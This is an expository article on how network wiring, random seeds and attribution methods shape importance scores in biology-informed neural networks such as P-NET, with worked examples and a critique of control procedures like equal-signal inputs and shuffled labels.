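# Separating architectural bias from data signal in neural network importance scores

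## What an importance score reflects besides the data

An importance score measures how much an input feature or an internal node matters to a neural network's output. A feature might be one pixel of an image or the mutation status of one gene. Engineers use these scores to find out what a model relies on, and biologists use them to choose genes and pathways for laboratory study, taking a high score as evidence about a disease. That inference can fail even when the score describes the network correctly, because the score also depends on the network's wiring, and the wiring's effect can persist when the data change. Researchers have devised several controls to estimate this effect, and they developed those for internal nodes mainly on networks wired to follow known biological pathways.

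A neural network is a mathematical function built from small units called nodes, arranged in successive layers. The first layer holds the measured features. A node in a later layer multiplies each value it receives by the weight of that connection, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Nodes between the first layer and the output are called hidden nodes. The output might be the probability that a tumour has spread.

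A network's architecture specifies which nodes connect to which, and by what operations. A designer chooses it in advance, and it stays fixed while training sets the weights. Training starts from random weights, runs examples with known answers (labels) through the network, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Many settings of the weights usually fit the examples about equally well, so the final weights depend partly on the starting weights. A random seed, the number that fixes the training program's random draws, determines the starting weights. Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different starting weights, are called replicate networks.

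A visible neural network is a sparse network whose hidden nodes, unlike those in an ordinary network, are assigned to known things, such as genes or pathways (groups of molecules that act together in a cell), and whose connections follow prior knowledge. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 papers that built such networks, under various names. These networks are attractive because a hidden node's score is easy to interpret. If the node for cell-cycle control scores high, cell-cycle control seems to matter in the disease. But relying on prior knowledge also makes the scores vulnerable to bias, because biological knowledge is very uneven and the network's connections are uneven in the same way.

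### How attribution methods compute a score

An attribution method is a procedure that computes importance scores from a network. Write $F(x)$ for the output on an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The most basic score is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ alone moves slightly. Multiplying by the feature's value gives gradient times input, $x_i \, \partial F(x)/\partial x_i$. In a linear model this is the coefficient times the feature value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the output.

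Both scores break down where the network's response has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case, $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

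$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. The scores of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

DeepLIFT reaches a similar result without the integral. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare every node's activation with its activation on a reference input. If $t$ is the output's activation and $t^0$ its value on the reference, the difference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$, and the method divides it into contributions $C$ such that

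$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t .$$

For a node that applies a single-input function, such as a ReLU, the method's Rescale rule replaces the slope $dy/dx$ used in an ordinary gradient calculation with the ratio $\Delta y / \Delta x$. These ratios, called multipliers, chain from layer to layer much as derivatives do, so one backward pass yields a contribution for every node. In the flat example, the ratio from baseline to input is $1/2$ and the difference in $x$ is 2, so the contribution is again 1.

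Because the calculation passes through every layer, it can stop at a hidden layer and return scores for the nodes there. Integrated gradients can also score hidden nodes. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) defines the conductance of a hidden node as the flow of attribution through it. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proves that conductance equals path integrated gradients computed at the hidden layer. It also reports that DeepLIFT is faster and performs well in practice, though it lacks the same theoretical guarantees.

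A blunter approach is to nudge a hidden node and watch the output. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, add a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the node's activation $h_j$, then subtract the same amount, and compute

$$P_j = \left| \frac{F(h_j + \varepsilon) - F(h_j - \varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon} \right|$$

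with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, averaging over samples before taking the absolute value. This perturbation score is in effect a numerical gradient with respect to the node. It ignores how large the node's activation is, while DeepLIFT and integrated gradients do take account of that, and the difference turns out to matter below. The absolute value is there because the sign of a hidden node is arbitrary. A network can flip the signs of a node's incoming and outgoing weights and compute much the same thing, so the sign of the raw score varies at random from one replicate to the next.

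### A baseline is part of the method, a control is a separate measurement

The baseline in integrated gradients and the reference in DeepLIFT are the same kind of object. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes the reference as a typical uninformative value that the user chooses. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) adds that the model should output a score near zero for the baseline, as an image classifier does for an all-black image.

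The baseline, this uninformative input, determines what the score measures, so it isn't a control on the score. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) explained one network's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. Against a baseline drawn from the general population, age and gender accounted for much of the score. Against a baseline of older men, gender dropped out, age became less important, and physical activity became more important. The network and its weights did not change. The choice of baseline can also distort the score. With an all-black baseline, black pixels got little credit even where they visibly mattered, because a pixel that equals its baseline value has no difference to explain.

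A control removes or equalises the signal in the data and then scores the same features or nodes again. Most of the controls here require training a second network, for example on randomly assigned labels. A node's score under a control is its control score. DeepLIFT's users sometimes shuffle data too, which can be mistaken for a control. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues average over references made by shuffling the letters of the original sequence. But those shuffled sequences go into a network already trained on real data, so its weights still include any effect the wiring had on them during training.

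### Five influences on one number

Users want importance scores to reflect the relation between inputs and labels. If mutations in a gene are associated with metastasis, the gene should get a high score in a network that has learned this.

The structure of the inputs separately affects importance scores. When two features carry the same information, a network may use either one or both, and the labels don't determine how to split the credit between them. The scores also depend on the number and scale of the features, including those that carry no information.

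Architecture affects the importance scores of input features as well as hidden nodes. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, trained networks to tell influenza-infected lung cells from uninfected ones, with one branch for proteins and one for metabolites. They added random noise features to the metabolite branch and checked whether the real features kept their ranks under SHAP (here a variant of DeepLIFT). When the protein branch had layers of 128 nodes, the ranks changed as noise increased, and resizing the layers to match the inputs made the ranks more stable but reduced accuracy. When that branch started with layers of 512 nodes, keeping the sizes fixed gave more stable ranks than resizing them, so a layer size chosen out of habit partly determines the ranking.

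Starting weights are the fourth influence, and training settings such as penalties on large weights can strengthen or weaken their effect.

Finally, an importance score reflects the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model or from artefacts of altering the data. One of these axioms, implementation invariance, requires that two networks receive identical scores if they compute the same function for every input. This gives only limited protection against the influence of architecture, because two architectures trained on the same data generally end up computing different functions, and the axiom doesn't constrain which function training will find. It also doesn't help with scores for hidden nodes, because those nodes are part of the implementation.

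### Architectural bias and seed-to-seed variation

Replicate networks that share an architecture, dataset, training procedure and attribution method, but differ in random seed, give each node $j$ a spread of scores with mean $\bar{S}_j$. The scatter around this mean is seed-to-seed variation. Architectural bias is the part of $\bar{S}_j$ that comes from the architecture and would be there whatever relation between inputs and labels the data contained. Averaging the scores of 50 replicates reduces the standard deviation due to seeds about sevenfold, but it doesn't reduce architectural bias, because the same bias is present in every replicate.

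Researchers have measured both most directly on P-NET. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, built it to predict from a tumour's genome whether a prostate cancer is primary or metastatic. They trained and tested it on 1,013 patients, 333 with metastatic, treatment-resistant disease and 680 with primary tumours. Each gene node receives three inputs, for mutation, extra copies and deletion of that gene. Gene nodes connect to the pathways that contain them, and specific pathways connect to broader ones, following Reactome, a public pathway database. Multiplying the weights by a matrix of zeros and ones removes every connection that Reactome does not list. That leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same nodes.

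Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, report that P-NET has 9,229 genes in one layer and 3,073 pathways across five more. (The original P-NET paper reports 3,007 pathways.) P-NET's scores come from DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. For each node, the program sums the contributions over all test patients and takes the absolute value of the total, so contributions of opposite sign in different patients can cancel.

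The published P-NET rankings came from one set of random seeds. Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained the network 50 times, changing only the seeds. The replicates predicted about as well as the original. Many nodes kept similar scores, but a significant number did not, and in the fifth and sixth layers the original's top node ranked second in the replicates. There is no reason to prefer the original seeds, so the published ranking is one sample from a distribution of possible rankings.

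DTox shows how wide that distribution can get. *Knowledge-guided deep learning models of drug toxicity improve interpretation* (Hao, Romano and Moore, 2022) presents this visible network, designed to predict how compounds respond in toxicity tests and to infer the pathways responsible. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained it with its original seed and 50 others, on 500 compounds described by their predicted binding to 361 proteins. The correlation of importance scores between pairs of replicates ranged from 0.98 down to −0.98, so the biological interpretations they support ranged from nearly identical to opposite.

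Other networks fall in between. In *Phenotype prediction using biologically interpretable neural networks on multi-cohort multi-omics data*, van Hilten, van Rooij and colleagues (2024) trained visible networks with ten seeds each to recognise smokers from blood samples. Accuracy barely changed between seeds, and some genes were important in every run, but a gene's share of the total weight could differ notably. In the influenza networks of Claborne and colleagues, a molecule that ranked among the most important in one run could fall below the median in another.

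Redundancy explains at least some of this. Fortelny and Bock simulated a network in which two hidden nodes carried the same information and trained it repeatedly. Across replicates, when one node scored higher, the other tended to score lower (correlation −0.79). The correlation rose to 0.99 when they used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden nodes at each training step and so keeps the network from relying on either node alone.

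Stability across random seeds rules out seed-to-seed variation as the source of an importance score, but it doesn't rule out architectural bias, so a stable score can still be wrong. In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt P-NET and compared the top 20 genes across runs. The top genes were more consistent for sparse networks than for dense ones, but much less consistent than for random forests and support vector machines, two older kinds of model. Pathway scores were also more stable in P-NET than in an equally sparse network with random connections, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that P-NET's connections are biologically relevant. They may be right, but if the wiring alone determined the scores, a network with a few very well-connected pathways would also give those pathways consistently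 high scores.

### Two nodes with equally informative inputs

A network with ten inputs and two hidden nodes is small enough to solve by hand and shows where the bias comes from. Node A sums two of the inputs, and node B sums the other eight. Every input equals the label signal $s$, so each predicts the label perfectly and the data give no reason to prefer one over another. Only the outgoing weights, $a$ for node A and $b$ for node B, are learned.

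Node A's activation is $2s$ and node B's is $8s$. The output $2sa + 8sb$ should equal $s$, which requires

$$2a + 8b = 1 .$$

Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation, including $a = 1/2$, $b = 0$, which uses only node A, and $a = 0$, $b = 1/8$, which uses only node B. Training tends to favour small weights, either because the designer adds a penalty on their squares, as Fortelny and Bock do, or because the weights start near zero and move only as far as necessary. The solution with the smallest $a^2 + b^2$ has weights proportional to the equation's coefficients, so $a = 2k$ and $b = 8k$. Substituting these gives $4k + 64k = 1$, so $k = 1/68$.

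| | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs summed | 2 | 8 |
| Activation | 2s | 8s |
| Outgoing weight | 2/68 | 8/68 |
| Contribution to the output | 4s/68 | 64s/68 |
| Share of the output | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| Perturbation score | 2/68 | 8/68 |

The connection count affects a node's contribution twice, through its activation and through its outgoing weight. Node B has four times the activation of node A. Training also gives it four times the outgoing weight, because a small step in $b$ moves the output four times as far as the same step in $a$. The contributions of A and B are therefore in the ratio 1 to 16. Gradient times activation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give this ratio, since the network is linear and zero is a suitable reference for all three. The perturbation score depends only on the outgoing weight, so it gives 1 to 4. The size of an architectural bias therefore depends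 on both the architecture and the attribution method, and a figure obtained with one method does not carry over to another.

These scores describe the network accurately, since 94.1% of its output arrives through node B, but they don't show that node B's inputs are more informative.

Changing the reference value doesn't change the shares. If every input has the reference value $s_0$, the contributions become $4(s - s_0)/68$ and $64(s - s_0)/68$, which are still 5.9% and 94.1% of the total. The bias also affects the scores of the input features. Each input of node A contributes 2.9% of the output, and each input of node B contributes 11.8%. A plain linear model with ten separate weights would, by the same smallest-weights rule, give every input 10%. The difference between the features' scores comes only from the architecture, because all ten features are identical in the training data.

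The example also shows how seeds come in. Suppose there is no penalty and training simply follows the gradient of the squared error from starting weights $a_0$ and $b_0$. Every step then points in the direction $(2, 8)$, and node A's final share works out as

$$\frac{4 + 128\,a_0 - 32\,b_0}{68} .$$

Starting from $a_0 = 0.1$ and $b_0 = 0$, node A ends with a 24.7% share. Starting from $a_0 = -0.1$, it ends with −12.9%, and node B's share is correspondingly larger. If the starting weights average zero, node A's share averages 5.9% over many replicates. The architecture produces this average under equal signal, and the spread around it is seed-to-seed variation.

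The imbalance depends on the nodes' operations as much as on the wiring. If both nodes averaged their inputs instead of summing them, both activations would be $s$ and the shares would be equal. P-NET's hidden nodes pass their sums through tanh, which levels off near 1. With tanh in the two-node network and a weak signal of $s = 0.1$, node A's share is about 8%. With $s = 1$, both nodes are close to their maximum and its share is about 48%. The same wiring can therefore produce a large bias or almost none, depending on the scale of the inputs, so counting connections isn't enough to determine the size of the bias.

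The two nodes come from a larger network that Fortelny and Bock simulated, in which A is connected to two lower nodes and B to eight. When they trained the network on inputs that all predicted the output equally well, B again had the higher perturbation score.

### Reachability, betweenness and degree in P-NET

Real pathway networks are far more uneven than 2 against 8, with a few nodes, called hubs, having many more connections than most others. A node can also receive information through indirect connections. Its reachability is the number of nodes that can pass information to it along paths of any length. In the network that Fortelny and Bock built for immune-cell signalling, most hidden nodes could receive information from only a small fraction of the input genes.

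Esser-Skala and Fortelny correlated P-NET's importance scores with three such properties of its nodes, namely reachability, betweenness (a measure based on how many of the shortest paths between other pairs of nodes run through a given node) and degree (the number of direct connections). The scores correlated strongly with reachability and betweenness, and less with degree. Reachability and betweenness were also highly correlated with each other, which they attribute to the network's one-way, layered structure, so the analysis can't show which of the two matters more. Reachability also can't explain how individual genes rank, because every gene node has the same three inputs and therefore the same reachability. Genes differ only in what they connect to in later layers.

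These correlations appeared in scores that P-NET had already corrected for connectivity. Elmarakeby and colleagues knew that much-studied genes and pathways belong to many groups and could score high for that reason. Their adjustment divides a node's score by its degree $d$ (incoming plus outgoing connections), but only if $d$ exceeds the mean by more than five standard deviations.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that a local measure such as degree cannot correct a global effect. For example, a pathway with two sub-pathways of 100 genes each has only two incoming connections but receives information from 200 genes. A pathway connected directly to ten genes has a higher degree but receives information from far fewer genes. Dividing importance scores by degree therefore reduces the second pathway's score more, when the first needs the larger correction.

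The formula itself has three weaknesses. It adjusts only nodes whose degree is more than five standard deviations above the mean. Whatever the distribution of degrees, these are fewer than 4% of nodes, so at least 96% of the scores stay unchanged. The adjustment is also abrupt at the threshold. If the cut-off fell between 49 and 50 connections, a node with 49 would keep its full score, while a node with 50 would have its score divided by 50. Finally, dividing by degree is too weak a correction even where it applies. In the two-node example, the degrees are 3 and 9, counting the outgoing connection, and dividing the contributions by them reduces the ratio between the larger and the smaller from 16 to about 5.

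A correlation with reachability doesn't prove bias by itself. Broad pathways include more genes, some of which may drive the disease, and a node that receives more real signal should score higher. But Esser-Skala and Fortelny found the same strong correlations after training P-NET on randomly assigned labels, which left no real signal to learn.

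## Control inputs in which every feature predicts the label

Random labels take the signal out of the data. Fortelny and Bock did the opposite and put a signal into every feature. They trained their networks a second time on artificial data, called control inputs, in which each feature was meant to predict the label as well as any other. Some hidden nodes still scored higher than others, and the researchers put this down to the wiring. Esser-Skala and Fortelny later ran a version of the same control on P-NET. The reasoning goes like this:

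1. In the control inputs, all features are equally informative about the label.
2. If all features are equally informative, the data give no reason to prefer one hidden node to another.
3. Differences due to random starting weights average out over replicate networks, so any difference that persists comes from the architecture.
4. The architecture shifts the scores in the same way when the network trains on real data.

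The first three premises support a conclusion only about the control networks. Correcting a real score also requires the fourth premise, which is the hardest to defend.

### Making control inputs from gene expression

A knowledge-primed neural network is Fortelny and Bock's version of a visible neural network. Its hidden nodes represent proteins that relay signals inside a cell, and its connections represent regulatory relationships recorded in public databases. In a living cell, a signal travels from a receptor on the surface through signalling proteins to transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. The network runs in the opposite direction, from the measured activity of the genes to the transcription factors that regulate them, then to the signalling proteins, and finally to a prediction about the receptor. Gene activity is measured by single-cell RNA sequencing,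 which counts the RNA fragments (reads) from each gene in each cell.

To make control inputs, Fortelny and Bock add up the reads of all cells in one class, such as the unstimulated cells, to get an average expression profile. They create a second profile by randomly doubling or halving each gene's value. They then simulate single cells by drawing reads at random from one profile or the other, with read totals based on those of the real cells. Each simulated cell is labeled with the profile it came from.

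The direction has to vary from gene to gene because the network's input is each gene's share of the cell's total. Doubling every gene's value would leave the shares unchanged and remove the signal.

The recipe gives every gene the same fold change, but genes with more reads carry more information about the label. If a gene averages 100 reads per cell in one profile and 200 in the other, its count identifies the profile almost without error. If it averages 0.1 and 0.2, most cells of either kind show no reads, and the best guess from that gene alone is right about 54% of the time. A gene with no reads in the first profile stays at zero when doubled. So the first premise holds only roughly for sequencing data, where many genes have very low counts. A transcription factor that regulates strongly expressed genes has an advantage unrelated to its number of connections.

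Leaving this flaw in has some merit, because weakly expressed genes are hard to measure in the real data too, and a control in which every gene could be measured perfectly would not match those conditions. But the control score then combines the effects of the wiring and of how well each gene can be measured, and the two cannot be separated using that score alone.

### The simulation with 12 hidden nodes

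Fortelny and Bock first tried the method on the simulated network that the two-node example comes from. Its 12 hidden nodes form two layers, with A and B in the upper layer and nodes 1 to 10 in the lower. Two of the lower nodes feed A and the other eight feed B. On control inputs, B scored higher than A, and both scored higher than the lower nodes, because all the information has to pass through A or B while each lower node carries only a small part of it.

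They then trained the same network on data in which only some inputs were predictive. Both nodes below A carried signal, but only one of the nodes below B did. The raw scores reflected both this difference and the wiring. Comparing them with the control scores clearly separated the two nodes, with A more important than its position would suggest and B less important.

The paper first describes B as connected to eight nodes, but later reports that "only one out of five" nodes below B is predictive. Eight is almost certainly right, because the lower layer has ten nodes and A accounts for two of them. "One out of five" can't be a proportion either, since a fifth of eight isn't a whole number. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because most of B's inputs are uninformative on either count, but eight is the better choice for rebuilding the simulation.

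The design of this test also favours the method. The well-connected node is the uninformative one, so any correction that penalises connections will move the scores in the right direction. A harder test would make the well-connected node the informative one and check whether it still scored highest after the correction.

### T cell receptor signalling

The first real application was to the T cell receptor, which immune cells use to recognise foreign molecules. The data covered 1,735 cells of a laboratory T cell line, some with the receptor stimulated and some without. Fortelny and Bock built the network by tracing the shortest known signalling paths from the receptor to every transcription factor it can reach, then connecting those factors to their target genes. The network had to predict from gene expression whether a cell had been stimulated.

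They trained it 90 times at each of six dropout levels, from 0 to 50%. At 10% dropout, the median correlation of node scores between replicates was 0.912, against 0.737 without dropout. Accuracy, measured by AUC, hardly changed. The median AUC was 0.982 with dropout and 0.984 without. AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen stimulated cell a higher output than a randomly chosen unstimulated one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

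That stability matters for the third premise because a control score and the real score it is compared with are only useful if replicates agree on them. Dropout also helps when many inputs predict the label, since a network can otherwise rely on a few and ignore the rest. In another simulation by Fortelny and Bock, ordinary training failed to separate hidden nodes that had several predictive inputs from nodes that had only one. Randomly switching off inputs during training forced the network to use all of them, and the scores then separated the two kinds of node.

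Comparing the real scores with control scores highlighted several proteins with known roles in T cell signalling, including parts of the NF-κB complex and the enzyme p38α. According to Fortelny and Bock, the network's structure would have dominated the biological information in the data without this correction. Finding proteins with known roles is encouraging, but the pathway is well studied and Fortelny and Bock had built the network around it.

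The receptor and ZAP70, an enzyme that relays the receptor's signal into the cell, ought to matter but are missing from the list. Both are at the top of the network, and both got the highest possible score on the real data and on the control inputs. The receptor is the output node, so nudging it moves the output by the same amount, and its perturbation score is 1 by definition, whatever the network has learned. ZAP70 scores about as high because it is next to the output. When a node scores at the maximum under both conditions, the difference is zero, which is no evidence about its role in the cell.

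Hubs have a milder form of the same problem. In the two-node example, the control gives node B, the hub, 94.1% of the output and node A 5.9%. If only B's inputs carry signal in the real data, B supplies 100% of the output and its difference score is 5.9 percentage points. If only A's inputs carry signal, A's difference score is 94.1 points. B's score is a sixteenth of A's, even though each node is the only source of the prediction in its own scenario, because all eight of B's inputs are informative in the control. A low difference score for a hub can therefore mean that the hub is unimportant or that its control score was already near the maximum.

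### Equal features do not make equal nodes

The second premise extends a claim about features to nodes, and that step fails when the data are noisy. Suppose each input equals the label signal plus its own independent noise, and the noise is twice the size of the signal. One input alone gives the right label 69% of the time, the average of two inputs 76%, and the average of eight 92%. Someone who could read only one of the two nodes should choose B, for a reason that comes from the data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny likewise explain that hubs score higher because they have access to more input features and so to more information.

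Whether to call this bias depends on what the score is for. If it is meant to show which nodes the prediction runs through, B's score is correct. But a biologist usually wants to know whether a pathway is involved in this particular disease, and a high score is weak evidence of that if the pathway would score high in any disease because it has many genes.

Noise also changes the size of the effect. If every input of the two-node example carries independent noise, the best linear prediction averages all ten inputs equally, which requires equal outgoing weights for the two nodes. With the same wiring, A's share of the output rises from 5.9% to 20%, and the perturbation scores of A and B become identical. A control score is therefore specific to the noise level of its inputs, and control inputs that are less noisy than the real data can overstate the hub's advantage.

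Networks also rely more on some features than on equally predictive others for reasons unrelated to hubs. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). The experiments used generated data with two features that each predicted the label 90% of the time. One was made more available by amplifying it, which is equivalent to scaling it up or supplying extra copies. Networks relied on the amplified feature more than the statistically best classifier would. With enough amplification, they relied on it more than on the other feature even when it was less predictive. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it worse.

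Noise explains why this result differs from the two-node example, which is also linear but strongly biased. Hermann and colleagues used features that predict the label imperfectly, so there is one best way to weight them and a linear model can find it. In the two-node example, every input predicts the label perfectly, so infinitely many solutions fit and the training procedure determines which one the model learns.

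Natural-looking features can differ in availability too. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image networks on pictures in which two properties, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how well a linear readout could recover these properties from the network before training. Both the architecture and the form of the images contribute to that order. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) ties availability to how fast a network learns a feature, using the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel depends on both the architecture and the inputs.

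The features in control inputs therefore have to be equally easy to learn as well as equally predictive, or the control score will partly reflect their scale and format. Fortelny and Bock reduce this problem by rescaling each gene's values to range from 0 to 1. P-NET avoids it more completely because each of its inputs is either present or absent.

The third premise needs qualifying because replicates remove the effect of starting weights, but what persists reflects the training procedure as well as the architecture. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* uses one network, the teacher, to generate noiseless labels, and trains a second, the student, on them with exactly the same sparse wiring. The student could reproduce the outputs perfectly without recovering the teacher's weights or pathway-node activations. Correct outputs therefore don't determine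 the hidden nodes, and the penalty on large weights, the dropout rate and the stopping rule all help select one of many solutions.

In the T cell network, the dropout setting depends on the wiring. Fortelny and Bock found that the network failed to learn unless they limited dropout for sparsely connected nodes, so they never dropped a node with only one parent (a parent is a next node towards the output). Using identical settings for the real and control training keeps such effects comparable, but control scores from one dropout rate or weight penalty shouldn't be used for a network trained with another.

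Some researchers skip the second training run and compare nodes of similar connectivity. *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score* does this for colorectal cancer, with a network whose connections carry learned curves instead of single weights. Adding up a gene's influence over all its connections gave a gene in 300 pathways a higher score than an equally informative gene in four, and genes for the cell's protein-disposal machinery filled the top of the list. Dividing by the number of connections overcorrected and ranked genes that belonged to only one pathway too high. The final method sorts the genes by number of connections into 12 groups of about 812 and scores each gene by how many standard deviations it is above its group's mean. This takes much less computation than training control networks and doesn't require artificial data. But it corrects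 only for the number of direct connections, which predicted the scores in P-NET less well than reachability did.

Neither approach can correct the prior knowledge itself. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* points out that in networks that pass messages along a biological graph, explanations will tend to overstate the importance of hubs because more paths run through them. Nodes are often hubs because researchers have studied them more. Equalising the features shows how much importance a node gains from its connections, but not which of those connections are in the graph only because researchers looked for them.

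### Deterministic inputs in P-NET

The P-NET version is simpler and more extreme. Esser-Skala and Fortelny use what they call deterministic inputs, setting every gene to mutated and amplified in metastatic samples and to normal in primary tumours. P-NET also has a third input per gene, for deletion, which carries no information here because the artificial data contain no deletions. This affects every gene equally, so it doesn't favour any of them.

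They trained 51 networks, one with the original seeds and 50 with new ones. The AUC was close to 1. Node scores differed clearly within each layer, and the differences were reproducible across the networks. This is more convincing evidence than the gene-expression version that P-NET's architecture alone can produce a stable ranking, because every gene carries identical information and no measurement noise gives hubs a statistical advantage.

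It is unclear how well that ranking describes the bias in P-NET's real scores. The correlation between scores from deterministic inputs and scores from real data was only 0.25, so a linear relation between them accounts for about 6% of the variance. The real scores may mostly reflect the data, or the architecture may affect them strongly but in a different way, in which case the control has measured the wrong bias. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, but several properties of the deterministic inputs make the second a serious possibility.

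The control task is far too easy because all metastatic samples are identical and so are all primary ones, which reduces about a thousand patients to two distinct examples. Any single gene is enough to tell them apart. Training adjusts weights in proportion to the remaining error, so once a few well-placed nodes have brought the error near zero, the rest change little. The control scores then largely reflect which nodes could move the output fastest. On real tumours, the network has to combine weak and conflicting evidence, so nodes that learn slowly may still be needed.

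The inputs also lie far outside the range of real data. No tumour has every gene mutated, and such strong inputs push P-NET's tanh units towards their maximum, where a well-connected node loses its advantage, as in the two-node example. Suppose one pathway receives input from 100 genes and another from 200, each through a weight of 0.05. The larger pathway is nearly twice as active when 3% of the genes are mutated, but the two are practically equal when all of them are. This is only an illustration, because trained weights would differ between the two conditions. But it may help to explain why Esser-Skala and Fortelny describe strong correlations with reachability and betweenness for networks trained on real tumour data, with either real or random labels, but don't mention one for the deterministic inputs, where the wiring should be the only thing left to correlate with.

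Both kinds of control input also replace the correlations between features found in real data. In real tumours, losing a stretch of chromosome removes neighbouring genes together, and in real cells, genes under the same regulator rise and fall together. The network's wiring affects how importance is divided among such features. In the deterministic inputs, every informative feature is a copy of every other, while in the simulated cells, genes vary almost independently within each class. Neither control would reveal a bias that arises only when particular genes change together.

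Finally, the real and control scores are on different scales. For the top nodes, real scores greatly exceeded control scores, which Esser-Skala and Fortelny take as a sign that those nodes are important beyond what the wiring explains. For many lower-ranked nodes, the control score equalled or exceeded the real one. Some of this pattern would appear regardless of the wiring, because DeepLIFT divides a fixed total among the nodes of a layer. If 9,229 equally informative genes share the total evenly, each gets about 0.01% of it. If ten genes in the real data carry half the signal, each gets 5%, more than 400 times as much. For any disease that depends on a few genes, the top nodes would therefore score far above this control and most others below it. Rescaling both sets of scores before comparing them reduces the problem, but it can't restore the missing correlations or make the task harder.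 When Esser-Skala and Fortelny later corrected P-NET's scores, they instead used the networks trained on random labels as the control.

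## Shuffled labels as a null dataset

A shuffled-label control keeps the real inputs but randomly reorders their labels. The researcher trains a new network on the shuffled data and scores its nodes in the usual way. Statisticians call the shuffled data a null dataset because shuffling removes the effect they are looking for, leaving only chance links between genes and diagnoses.

Shuffling the labels doesn't change the inputs. Each gene keeps its mutation frequency, neighbouring genes are still deleted together in the same tumours, and missing values stay missing. The network's wiring, the training settings and the number of patients stay the same. A strict shuffle also keeps the class sizes, which for P-NET are 333 metastatic and 680 primary labels. Esser-Skala and Fortelny instead labelled the patients at random "while ensuring equal class frequency". If that means equal numbers of patients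 in each class, their control changed the class balance as well as breaking the link between inputs and labels.

Shuffling the labels also breaks their links to confounders. Suppose most metastatic samples came from one hospital, and a node responds to a quirk of that hospital's sequencing. The node will score far above its control, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the hospital. A high score relative to this control is therefore evidence against a pure wiring effect, but it doesn't rule out a confounder.

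Since the structure of the inputs survives, the control score mixes its effects with those of the architecture. A model with no hidden nodes makes this easy to see. Give it one weight per gene, all starting at zero, and label half the patients +1 and half −1 at random. In the first training step, a gene's weight moves in proportion to the sum of the labels of the $n$ patients who carry the mutation. These labels mostly cancel, and what remains typically grows as $\sqrt{n}$. P-NET's scoring then adds up the gene's contributions over patients, which multiplies the weight by $n$ again, so the typical score grows as

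$$\sqrt{n} \times n = n^{3/2} .$$

A gene mutated in 300 patients typically scores 1,000 times as high as a gene mutated in three, although neither is related to the labels. The architecture treats the two genes identically, so this difference is not architectural bias.

### Randomised targets in ecology and random forests

The idea is older than visible neural networks. Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the “black box”*, proposed a randomisation test for the neural networks that ecologists were using. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, describe a variation that covers hidden nodes as well as inputs:

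1. Train a network on the real data. For each input, multiply its weight into each hidden node by that node's weight to the output, and add up the products. For each hidden node, compute its share of the total importance.
2. Shuffle the target values, retrain and compute the same quantities. Repeat this many times.
3. Keep an input or hidden node only if its real value exceeds 95% of its shuffled values.
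4. Remove the rest and start again, until everything that is left passes.

They tested the procedure on an artificial series in which each value depends on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, plus noise. The network started with 15 past values as inputs and five hidden nodes. The procedure kept only the three right inputs and removed all the hidden nodes, which is correct because the series is linear. A network from an early round still had all 15 inputs, and its largest weights were on the values 12 and 13 steps back, which are irrelevant. Its prediction error was 0.542, compared with 0.544 for the correct network, so the error did not reveal that the early network relied on the wrong inputs.

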